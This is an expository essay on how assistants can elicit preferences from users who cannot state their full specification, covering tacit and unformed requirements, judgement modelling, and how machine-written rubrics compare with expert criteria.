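# Preference elicitation for open-ended tasks whose users cannot state the full specification in advance

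## What does it mean that a user cannot state the specification?

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what a person wants so that someone else, or a machine, can act on it. Designers, software engineers and market researchers do this with methods ranging from questionnaires to prototypes. It is now also used with language-model assistants, which produce text, code or images from a written request. An assistant can turn two lines of instruction into a finished piece of work within minutes, and the user must then decide whether the work is any good. Many users decide confidently, even though they could not have written down beforehand what their decision would depend on.

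A *specification* is everything a result must satisfy for the user to accept it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *criterion* is one condition within a specification. A *candidate* is a concrete result, complete or partial, that the user sees and judges. A *verdict* is the user's yes or no to a candidate, plus a reason if the user gives one. The *brief* is the document people ordinarily call a specification, and it usually covers only part of the specification as defined here.

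A task is *open-ended* when many results would be acceptable and no answer key exists. One example from *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks for testing AI systems, is finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. The benchmark sets conditions for each task, 7.6 on average, but does not require a particular result. For a request to find a studio flat, different sets of properties can pass as long as the costs stay under the caps and the listings support the quoted rents. At least three curators agreed on each list of conditions before the scored runs, so an open-ended task can have a complete written specification. However, *EverydayBench* deliberately excludes the user's own satisfaction and unexpressed preferences from its standard. The difficulty starts when the user is the only authority on the criteria and has not written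 them down.

Suppose a grants officer at a small foundation asks an assistant for one-page, plain-language summaries of applications for the trustees to read before they meet. She rejects three drafts, although all three fit on a page and use plain language, as she asked. She says the summary of a youth theatre's application leaves out the sum requested. The summary of a river clean-up includes the sum, but when the assistant asks what is wrong with it, she can only say that it doesn't read right. She hesitates over the summary of a food bank's application for a van, then rejects it without giving a reason.

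### Three kinds of missing requirement

Putting the sum requested near the top is an *unexpressed requirement*, a criterion the user knows and could state if asked. The officer has always wanted it there because the trustees look for it first, but she did not think to write that down. The sign of such a requirement is that she answers a direct question about it promptly, and could have done so before she saw any draft.

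A *tacit requirement* is a criterion the user applies but cannot state. Suppose the river summary put her off because it repeats the applicant's praise of its own work as if the foundation had checked it. She would reject other drafts with the same fault, whatever the project, without being able to name it. The sign of a tacit requirement is consistent verdicts with no explanation, or with one that does not fit them. Philosophers call the general condition tacit knowledge.

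The van summary is a different case because it set out the project's risks beside its aims, and the officer had never considered whether a summary should. She has an *unformed requirement*, a criterion she does not yet hold but may come to hold when she sees candidates. She says she doesn't know when asked about risks, but she may settle on a lasting preference after seeing one version with them and one without. Until she has something to compare, neither her answers nor her verdicts are steady. Psychologists who study constructed preferences would say that the comparison helps to create the preference.

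*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) illustrates the unformed case with a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. The user asks for "a unique tone", cannot say which when the assistant asks, and then finds one version too emotional and the next too distant. The user comes to want an emotionally restrained but personally revealing essay only after several more turns. In the paper's formal model, the user has a set of requirements at each turn and can put only those into words. A second set contains refinements the user has not formed but could adopt. A refinement moves into the first set when the assistant asks about it specifically or shows a result that has it. For example, a user who knows only that a poem should include a pet cannot answer "what type of pet?", but may recognise that they want a cat when a draft contains one. The model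 assumes that users never drop a requirement once they have found it and that they can discover only what they were already disposed to want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications.

A single verdict rarely shows which kind of requirement lies behind it. Huang and colleagues mention a user who is moving from Florida to Minnesota and would expect advice on cold weather without asking for it. This requirement is unexpressed if the user just forgot to mention winter, but a user who has never lived through a cold winter may have no requirement until a plan brings the subject up. A requirement's label can also change, because a draft can give the user words for a criterion that was tacit an hour earlier.

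The closest published classification draws its lines in slightly different places. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and sorted them by the kind of gap each design presupposes in what the user wants. Their "indeterminate" gap matches the unformed requirement. Their "underexpressed" gap covers any case where the user has a specific answer in mind that has not reached the system, and one of their examples is a parent who knows exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but cannot give the criteria. That is a tacit requirement, and it is worth keeping apart from the merely unexpressed kind, because a direct question will recover the sum requested and will not recover mischief. (They treat tacitness elsewhere in their scheme, as a reason why people convey what they want through examples.)

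Ram and colleagues also call some details "underconstrained", meaning that no requirement is missing. A user who tells a system to add a sound to an audio scene may not care how loud it is, within reason. The officer probably has several such details, such as the date format, and if she accepts either version, that is a sign that the detail is underconstrained. Asking her about these details wastes her time. The review doesn't estimate how often each gap occurs in practice, because descriptions of systems don't reveal what their users think, and it could only classify the assumptions built into the systems.

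### Why a longer brief does not remove the problem

Having the officer write more helps with unexpressed requirements if she thinks of them. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) helps explain why she might not. It lists the features of a well-structured problem, beginning with a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. An architect designing a house has neither. The client mentions a budget and the size of the family or the number of rooms, but most of the goals are still open after all their conversations. Further requirements emerge as the design proceeds. For example, the architect recalls the indoor temperature the heating has to maintain and the coldest weather it has to cope with only when he starts designing the heating. Each small part of the design is well structured by the time he works on it, although the design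 as a whole never is.

Simon attributed this to the limits of memory. A person can attend to very little at once but remembers a great many things that might matter, so almost any large problem looks ill structured to the person solving it. He denied that a real boundary separates ill-structured problems from well-structured ones. He saw no gain in gathering everything relevant at the outset, because the solver would still have to search it for what each step needs. He also warned that some criteria may never come to mind, and that the architect may not notice when a late change undoes a requirement that an earlier version met. Simon was describing the designer's memory, but the client's works the same way. To write a complete brief, the officer would have to think of every way a summary can go wrong without a summary in front of her to remind her.

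In the same year, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber made a stronger claim in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that for what they called wicked problems, mostly in social policy, the information a planner needs to understand the problem depends on the planner's idea for solving it. A planner who thinks of poverty as a shortage of jobs needs different facts from one who thinks of it as a failure of schooling. Stating the problem fully would therefore require listing every conceivable solution first. In Simon's account, the missing requirement is already in memory and needs a cue to bring it up, but in Rittel and Webber's it may depend on an attempt that nobody has made yet, as the officer's question about risks depended on a draft that included them.

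Only part of Rittel and Webber's argument applies to summaries. They also held that every attempt at a wicked problem has lasting effects, so planners cannot learn by trial and error. A planner cannot build a motorway as an experiment, for example. A one-page summary takes almost no effort to produce and can easily be discarded. The officer's problem therefore resembles a wicked problem in how its formulation develops, but a failed attempt does far less harm.

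A longer brief does little to capture tacit requirements, because people write what they can put into words. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a paper on a system that interviews people about what they want to see online, cites a finding that people who automate tasks for themselves often write simple "when this happens, do that" rules because those are the only parts of their intentions they can easily express. Their actual goals may be more complex. A brief can therefore grow by several pages without getting any closer to the criterion the user will judge the result by. Users cannot write down requirements they have not yet formed, and under pressure to be complete they may guess. Ram and colleagues found that the systems in their review almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, so a system is likely to treat the guess as no less binding than the rest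 of the brief.

Even people whose job is to write criteria need to look at results. In *EverydayBench*, groups of at least three curators tested their criteria on good and bad pilot results, then revised them until they accepted valid alternatives and penalised known failures.

### What people put into a brief

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what experienced users write when they try to be complete. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all of whom had used long-running AI tools extensively. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, such as a gesture-driven musical instrument or the plan for a major home renovation, and imagined handing it to a new team member. Participants then wrote two briefs (the paper calls them specifications), one for a human colleague and one for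 an AI system that could search the internet, run code and write documents. They had 20 minutes for each brief, in an order that varied between participants, and were interviewed afterwards.

The documents for the AI system averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Both kinds contained the reasons for the project, its goals and success criteria, milestones, check-in arrangements, and open questions. In the documents for the AI system, every participant also specified the output format, down to templates and lists of deliverables. One wanted a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of his research. Eight participants specified which sources to use, and about half set conditions under which the system had to stop and report.

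They left most of this out when writing for the colleague. They offered possible directions and reasons to care about the project, and trusted the reader to fill the gaps. The participant with the renovation said he would keep only the first two paragraphs for a person, which would cut his long list of sources. Another worried that an AI system, told to use a database, would pick a powerful one that is very hard to maintain, where a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. He had wanted easy maintenance all along, but relied on the colleague to supply that criterion. He described the human's task as working out requirements that are "unspoken and probably unexplored", which comes close to covering both requirements a user hasn't expressed and those the user hasn't yet formed.

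The participants said in interviews that their documents felt complete, but some also said that people often lack a clear picture of what they want when a project begins. The study cannot resolve this tension because nobody carried out the projects, so no participant had a result to reject. It does show that experienced users roughly double the length of a brief when they distrust the reader's judgement, and that much of the added text is about how to do the work. Lists of sources and stopping rules do little to specify what would make the result acceptable. The sample was also small and drawn from one technology company, and the participants had the models of 2025 in mind, so their distrust may now be more outdated than their writing habits.

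The best available figures on when people state their requirements come from a different sort of conversation, in which one person recommends films to another. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well assistants find out what a reader wants in a book, reports these figures for ReDial, a collection of 11,348 such dialogues. People volunteered 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin, gave 52% in answer to a question, and stated the remaining 12% only after a suggestion.

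The 52% look like unexpressed requirements, since people stated them when asked. The 12% may or may not be tacit ones. A person who says "something older" after hearing a title may have known this all along and seen no reason to mention it, or may have formed the wish on hearing the title. The three shares add up to 100%, so they cover only requirements that people eventually put into words and exclude any that stayed tacit to the end of the conversation. Genre, era and origin are also among the easiest things about a film to name, so the shares are a poor guide to tasks where the user's complaint is that a page doesn't read right.

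## Why can people judge a result without being able to state their criteria?

A grants officer who rejects a page because it doesn't read right is using some kind of knowledge, since she would reject other pages with the same fault. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and the name is now standard. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and his first examples were cycling and swimming. A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

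Polanyi explained this by distinguishing *focal* awareness of a whole from *subsidiary* awareness of its parts. When we recognise a face, we attend to the face and rely on the eyes, mouth and chin without attending to them. We can describe what we attend to, but we describe what we rely on badly or not at all. He thought that doctors recognise diseases and taxonomists recognise insects in the same way, and that both have to learn to do so by practising under a teacher. The officer likewise attends to whether a page would serve her trustees and relies on its tone, order and emphasis. When the assistant asks which feature is wrong, she has to inspect the features one at a time, which is not how she reached her verdict.

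Two of Polanyi's cases bear on what to show people who cannot state their criteria. The British police of his day kept a slide file of 550 facial features, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin closest to the suspect's. The resulting picture was useful only as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and recognised him only on seeing a film of him walking about. People can often choose a feature they could not describe, but a set of parts, or even a complete still image, may leave out what they rely on.

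Polanyi accepted that other people can sometimes discover a person's tacit knowledge. He thought motion studies could identify some, but never all, of the movements in a skill. He also cited an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned, while the experimenters knew which were right. An observer can therefore know a rule that the person following it cannot state.

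### What could be written down, and at what cost

The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. His summary of the scheme in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* calls knowledge *relational* when it has stayed unspoken for no deep reason. For example, someone may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. People can make such knowledge explicit, a bit at a time, with little more than a conversation. Most of it consists of unexpressed requirements, such as the officer's wish to see the sum requested near the top, and is not tacit in the stricter sense used here.

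*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work. The cyclist may never be able to explain it, but scientists could in principle explain it through a research project.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins holds that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". In one of his examples, engineers can mechanise much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He also imagines a martial artist who wins by hitting an opponent on the head with a baseball bat, a move that only the community's criteria make wrong.

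The baker is an awkward example for anyone who hopes to elicit a full specification, because users also judge candidates by deciding whether a finished product is acceptable. However, Collins denies that anyone can state the rule for every case, while the officer needs only for next month's summaries to be mostly acceptable. Collins also set out his scheme in a 2010 book, before anyone had trained large language models on the writing of whole communities. He leaves room for such surprises, since he claims only that we can see no route from what we know now.

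Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them, so any of them could be behind a complaint like "It doesn't read right."

### Does knowing how come down to knowing facts?

Some philosophers doubt that a skilled judge is following anything that could be stated. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something cannot be defined as knowing that something is the case. He rejected the view that acting intelligently means consulting a fact or rule and then applying it. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly, so on that view doing it well would require consulting a second rule, which would require a third, and no one could ever begin to act.

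The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that philosophers still disagree about how this argument works. One reconstruction needs the premise that nobody can use a piece of knowledge without first thinking about it. An opponent can reject this premise, because people turn door handles without first considering that handles open doors.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposing view, intellectualism, in *Knowing How* (2001). On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way you could swim. But an instructor can point at a swimmer and correctly tell a beginner that she could swim like that, and the beginner can believe this and still not know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that she must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly in a form that can guide her own movements.

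If Ryle is right, a list of criteria can never amount to the ability to judge. A person who receives the officer's list must still know how to apply "plain language" to a sentence about river sediment, and how to apply any further instructions that explain it. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the officer does know a fact about what makes a summary good, but she may be able to express it only by pointing at a good summary and saying "like that". On either view, descriptions can't fully replace examples. The views differ on whether a complete truth exists that the list could approach.

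I doubt that much elicitation work depends on the answer. An assistant needs a description that predicts the officer's verdicts, whether or not it captures her skill, just as a physicist can describe how a bicycle stays upright without being able to ride one.

### Why people's own reasons can mislead

A user who confidently gives the wrong reason for rejecting a draft does more damage than one who says she doesn't know why, which an assistant can work around. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking inward and reporting what they find. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

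In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said it hadn't.

Another of their experiments is closer to judging drafts. They gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and cut one or both of two descriptive passages from some copies. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported (less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale). Yet 86% of the students who had read the description of a baby's messy crib said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked the passages predicted almost the same effects, which suggests that both groups were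 drawing on shared ideas about what makes fiction moving.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that its subjects had some access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that researchers who cite the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could accurately report how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced her comparison.

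This objection matters for elicitation because being on the right was never one of the shoppers' criteria for good stockings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people overlook influences on their judgments, but weaker evidence that they don't know their own standards. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to report a cause accurately when it is both noticeable and plausible. A missing sum of money is both, so the officer's complaint about it deserves more trust than anything she says about tone.

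Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991) with 49 students and five strawberry jams, which trained tasters had ranked from 1st to 44th for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. In a second experiment, giving reasons also moved students' choices of university courses away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people who are asked for reasons focus on features that are easy to name and then judge by those.

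One weakness of the jam study is that it used *Consumer Reports* as the standard, since a student who disagrees with the magazine about jam has not made a mistake. Wilson and other colleagues partly addressed this in 1993 with an experiment in which students chose a poster to take home. Those who had first given reasons were less satisfied with their choice some weeks later. Whether giving reasons does harm also depends on the task. In 2000, McMackin and Slovic found that it made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of a river. The officer's judgment that a text "doesn't read right" seems closer to the advertisement task, so it would be prudent to record her verdict before asking her to explain it.

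### Recovering a policy from judgements

If explanations are unreliable, researchers can analyse the verdicts instead, using a method called *bootstrapping* (unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name). They collect many decisions by one judge, describe each case by a few measurable features, and compute the feature weights that best reproduce the decisions. They then use the weighted sum in place of the judge.

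Suppose the officer scores eight drafts from 0 to 10. Someone else notes whether each draft puts the amount requested near the top and whether it presents the applicant's praise of its own work as fact.

| Sum near the top | Praise repeated as fact | Her scores | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 9, 7 | 8 |
| no | no | 6, 6 | 6 |
| yes | yes | 4, 4 | 4 |
| no | yes | 3, 1 | 2 |

The best-fitting formula starts at 6, adds 2 if the sum is near the top, and subtracts 4 if the draft repeats praise as fact. The officer has never mentioned praise, but it affects her scores twice as much as the criterion she did mention. The formula gives 8 to the two drafts that she scored 9 and 7. If she scored the second lower only because she was tired, the formula applies her criteria more consistently than she did. If she was responding to something that nobody had recorded, the formula leaves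 out one of her criteria.

Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) is the classic test of whether a model of a person's judgements can outperform the person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, while linear models fitted to each clinician's judgements averaged 0.31. The usual explanation for this small gain is that the model applies the clinician's policy more consistently than the clinician does.

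For elicitation, it matters more whether a model reproduces the judge's own decisions. Robyn Dawes tested this in 1971 on a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon. A formula using test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's undergraduate college correlated at 0.78 with the committee's ratings. It could have screened out 55% of the applicants without rejecting anyone the committee admitted.

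A model can predict a judge's decisions well even if its weights are not the judge's own. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that random weights, as long as each had the right sign, predicted about as well as weights fitted to the judges. On Goldberg's data the random weights averaged 0.30. When good features tend to occur together, many different formulas give nearly the same ranking. A model will also reproduce influences that the judge would disown. For example, one fitted to the stocking choices would give a large weight to being on the right. Finally, the analysis can find only what someone has thought to record, as someone had with the officer's dislike of unearned praise in the example.

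### When a language model writes the rules

A language model can propose features in words, which eases that last restriction. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. Each conversation in the study ends with a mistake by a pupil in the first to fifth grade, and is paired with a novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert teachers and turned their accounts into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The study used this framework as the experts' own best statement of their criteria.

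Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. The version they later showed to people had eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and "Ask Probing Questions". For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one list without seeing any conversations and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

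In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to answer mistakes in 122 new conversations, then scored the answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Answers guided by the list from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher on average than those guided by the experts' framework. The list written without conversations did no better than the framework, so the examples contributed to the higher score. Holding the model to three steps lowered scores by about 0.09 points.

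The second study tested the guidance on people who had never tutored mathematics. After exclusions, each condition had 85 to 99 participants. Each participant wrote replies to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies for usefulness and caring.

| Guidance given to novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' framework | 0.43 |
| List written without conversations | 0.48 |
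| Three-step list from conversations | 0.46 |
| Unrestricted list from conversations | −0.09 |

The unrestricted list scored a statistically significant 0.52 points higher than the experts' framework. The gain was in caring, and usefulness did not differ significantly. About 60% of the replies written with this list opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the list created without conversations.

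The results that Cho and colleagues read as support for Polanyi have a more ordinary explanation. Any teacher could say that it helps to acknowledge a pupil's effort, and the experts' framework even includes encouragement in a long list of options. The experts seem to have been able to state this requirement but did not give it much prominence, and the novices may have found a direct instruction easier to follow than a list. The study shows that a model can get more usable advice from examples than interviews with four teachers yielded, but not that the teachers were unable to state that advice.

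General tips on correcting students, taken from university teaching websites, did not differ significantly in overall score from the list based on the conversations. The list scored higher on usefulness, and one set of tips scored higher on caring. A list produced with all 420 training conversations available through a search tool did score higher overall than the tips.

The scoring also calls for caution. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's overall scores (a rank correlation of 0.71), but less so on usefulness (0.54), and nobody measured whether pupils learned anything. GPT-4o's guided answers also outscored the experts' own replies, so a high score cannot simply mean closeness to what an expert would do. A more direct way to test whether the list recovers these teachers' knowledge would be to check whether it predicts which replies they accept. The main pattern held when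 xAI's Grok did the scoring, and when two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2025 ran the whole procedure. An older and weaker Claude model failed to produce useful guidance, so the method depends on a capable model.

### Which tacit requirements verdicts can reveal

A user's verdicts can reveal a tacit requirement when the candidates differ in the relevant feature, the user responds to it consistently, and a person or program can put it into words. The officer's dislike of unearned praise meets these conditions. An assistant could show her pairs of drafts that differ only in the praise, then write a one-sentence rule for her to confirm or reject. That rule may be enough to get the next draft accepted, so it seems too strong here to say, as the organisation theorist Tsoukas (2002) does, that tacit knowledge cannot be "captured" or "converted" at all and that we can only display it in what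 we do.

Other criteria take practice to apply even after someone has stated them. Polanyi mentions medical percussion, in which a doctor taps the patient's body and interprets the sound and feel. A textbook can describe the dull note that suggests fluid, but a student still has to learn to hear it. If a user's criterion works like this, it may be possible to infer a correct rule from her verdicts that an untrained grader cannot apply. She, or someone with her training, then has to keep judging the results.

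When the criterion is what a community will tolerate, belonging to that community helps a person judge the result. The officer knows how frank a summary can be about a weak application because she has sat through the trustees' meetings. A model may extend her past verdicts sensibly to similar cases, but they give much less guidance on the first application from a charity under investigation. Someone who belongs to the foundation has to decide what is fair in that case, and another member might decide differently.

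## What if success depends on which expert is asked?

If two members of the foundation would judge the same summary differently, the assistant needs to know whose judgement counts. In the simplest case, the user is the expert. The grants officer knows her trustees and is responsible for what they read, so a criterion drawn from her verdicts states what a summary must do for her to accept it. She was not necessarily wrong to reject the river summary just because a colleague would have accepted it.

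The officer's position changes when she relies on a standard she cannot apply. Suppose she wants each summary to describe the applicant's finances correctly, but has no training in charity accounts. Her criterion is that an accountant would find nothing wrong with the summary. She can state this, but her verdicts are almost no evidence of whether a draft meets it, because she cannot tell a wrong figure for the charity's reserves from a right one. An accountant has to supply the details, which become part of the specification only because she has chosen to defer.

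Accountants may also disagree about what a summary of a charity's finances should include. One may insist that it say how much of the money donors have restricted to particular uses, while another may think this figure would mislead trustees who can't interpret it. A criterion elicited from either accountant represents one side of a professional dispute, and calling it "the expert standard" hides the fact that somebody chose that side.

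People who work with experts can come to feel able to apply the experts' standard themselves. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes developers who worked with teaching experts to write criteria for a chatbot. The developers later thought they had a fair sense of how the experts would apply those criteria, and relied partly on their own judgement.

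In a test reported in Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues' *Rubricon* (2026), non-experts applied experts' written criteria to answers on professional tasks and matched the experts' verdicts on 64% of 367 judgements. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, did somewhat better on the same judgements, matching 72.5% (kappa 0.46). The officer may therefore need an accountant to apply the criteria as well as to write them.

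### What experts, lay users and language models each contribute

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compares the criteria that experts, lay users and language models wrote for the same tasks. The experts were five registered dietitians and five licensed maths teachers. The lay users were five people who had received professional dietary advice and five who had been helped by a tutor or teaching assistant. The five models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The data date from August 2024, so the results describe the language models of that time.

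Each participant wrote criteria for three requests, such as dietary advice for a young woman with Crohn's disease or a hint for a pupil stuck on an equation. They wrote their first criteria after reading only the request, then added or revised criteria after seeing three model-written answers. The table shows, for four subjects in nutrition, the average number of criteria each participant wrote before seeing the answers and the average number they added or revised afterward.

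| Subject | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Ease of understanding | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The dietitians contributed professional knowledge that the request did not mention. One wanted any recommended cereal to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. The dietitians wrote nothing about readability until they had answers to read. Lay users thought about layout and plain language from the start, but none wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe.

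The models' criteria mostly restated the request, and later ones described features the answers already had. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a criterion excluding them, but the models did not. In maths, a teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required the next steps too.

The experts also disagreed with one another at times. The discriminant is the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many solutions an equation has. After reading explanations of quadratic equations, one maths teacher wrote that an answer should not describe what the discriminant does, while another wanted its implications included. Szymanski and colleagues pooled the criteria by group, so their counts don't show how often experts disagreed.

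Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any output, in case the output narrows their standards, and asking lay users afterwards. This makes sense for standards the user borrows from an expert, since a dietitian's limit on sugar comes from her training. It suits the user's own requirements less well, because some of those are tacit or unformed until the user has something to judge. The researchers haven't tested this sequence or checked whether any group's criteria produce more reliable scores. Each group had only five people, so the averages are rough. No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other researchers have compared newer models with experts on far more tasks.

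### How closely machine-written rubrics match expert ones

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging results, often each with a weight. *Rubricon* is a method for writing rubrics without an expert. A language model, GPT-5.1 in the main tests, drafts five rubrics for a task. Rubricon keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones.

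To compare these machine-written rubrics with expert-written ones, Tkachenko and colleagues collected answers to each task from eight other models. GPT-5 mini scored the answers with each rubric, producing two rankings of the eight answers per task. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average correlation |
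|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance, law) | 656 | 0.516 |
| ProfBench (finance, consulting, physics) | 28 | 0.424 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 1,704 | 0.388 |
| ACE (shopping, DIY, gaming, food) | 80 | 0.385 |

The average correlation over the four benchmarks is 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. With eight answers, a correlation of 0.43 means that an answer's two ranks typically differ by about two and a half places (root mean square), compared with a little over three if the rankings were unrelated. The machine-written rubrics therefore capture part of the experts' ordering, but not enough to replace it on a single task.

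The correlation measures only order, so it cannot show whether the two rubrics would accept the same answers or how many criteria they share. Two quite different rubrics can produce similar rankings, just as Dawes and Corrigan's random weights did. The generating model also had help from an expert's step-by-step reasoning for PRBench, where the correlation is highest, and from an expert-written example answer for HealthBench.

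The comparison also lacks a second expert's independent rubric for each task. A score of 0.43 would be poor if two experts' rubrics usually correlated at 0.9, but close to the best anyone could expect if they correlated at 0.5. Qualified people sometimes agree that weakly. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same speech by language learners, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.39. Rating speech is too different from writing rubrics for this figure to be used as the ceiling for Rubricon's score.

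*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria in machine-written rubrics with those in human-written ones. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human one. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, whereas the machine-written one checked the arithmetic on an assumed rate.

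Zhang and colleagues also had seven models choose the better of two answers. The models matched human preferences 22 to 28 percentage points more often with the human rubric than with one they had written themselves. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the benchmark favours difficult cases, including many where the worse answer looks more polished. The human rubrics contain only the criteria a senior reviewer kept when merging two annotators' lists, so a machine-written criterion could count as unmatched even if one of the annotators had proposed it.

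### Telling noise from real disagreement

Rates of agreement between experts vary widely. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts applied fixed criteria to the same work, and pairs of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. That figure covers only how they applied the criteria, and they might still have disagreed about which criteria to include. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who scored students' written answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but on only 5 of 31 in economics.

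Two experts can disagree because they hold different standards, or because at least one of them judges inconsistently. Researchers can separate these causes by having each expert judge the same candidates twice, then comparing each expert's self-agreement with the agreement between the experts. For example, two experienced trustees could judge 40 summaries on two criteria, then judge them again two weeks later in a different order.

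| Criterion | Each trustee repeats their own verdict | The two agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the finances clearly | 28 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Is fair about the applicant's weaknesses | 36 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

The two trustees disagree about equally often on clarity and fairness, but for different reasons. On clarity, each trustee contradicts their own earlier verdict on 12 summaries and the other trustee's on 14. That difference is small and could easily be noise. On fairness, each contradicts their own earlier verdict on only 4 summaries but the other's on 16, so most of that disagreement reflects a real difference between the trustees.

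A short calculation estimates how much. Let *s* be the share of summaries on which a trustee contradicts their own verdict, *D* the share on which the two trustees disagree, and *d* the share on which their settled views differ. Where their settled views match, random slips make them disagree with probability *s*. Where their views differ, they disagree unless a slip hides it, so the probability is 1 − *s*. Therefore

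*D* = (1 − *d*)*s* + *d*(1 − *s*), which gives *d* = (*D* − *s*) / (1 − 2*s*).

For fairness, *d* = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.375, or 15 of the 40 summaries. For clarity, *d* = (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.125, or 5 summaries, which is too few to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

The formula assumes that both trustees slip equally often and that slips are equally likely on every summary, although borderline summaries probably produce more of them. Trustees who remember their first verdicts will look more consistent than they are, and a change of mind will look like a slip. If both trustees are inconsistent on a criterion, they may not yet have decided what they require.

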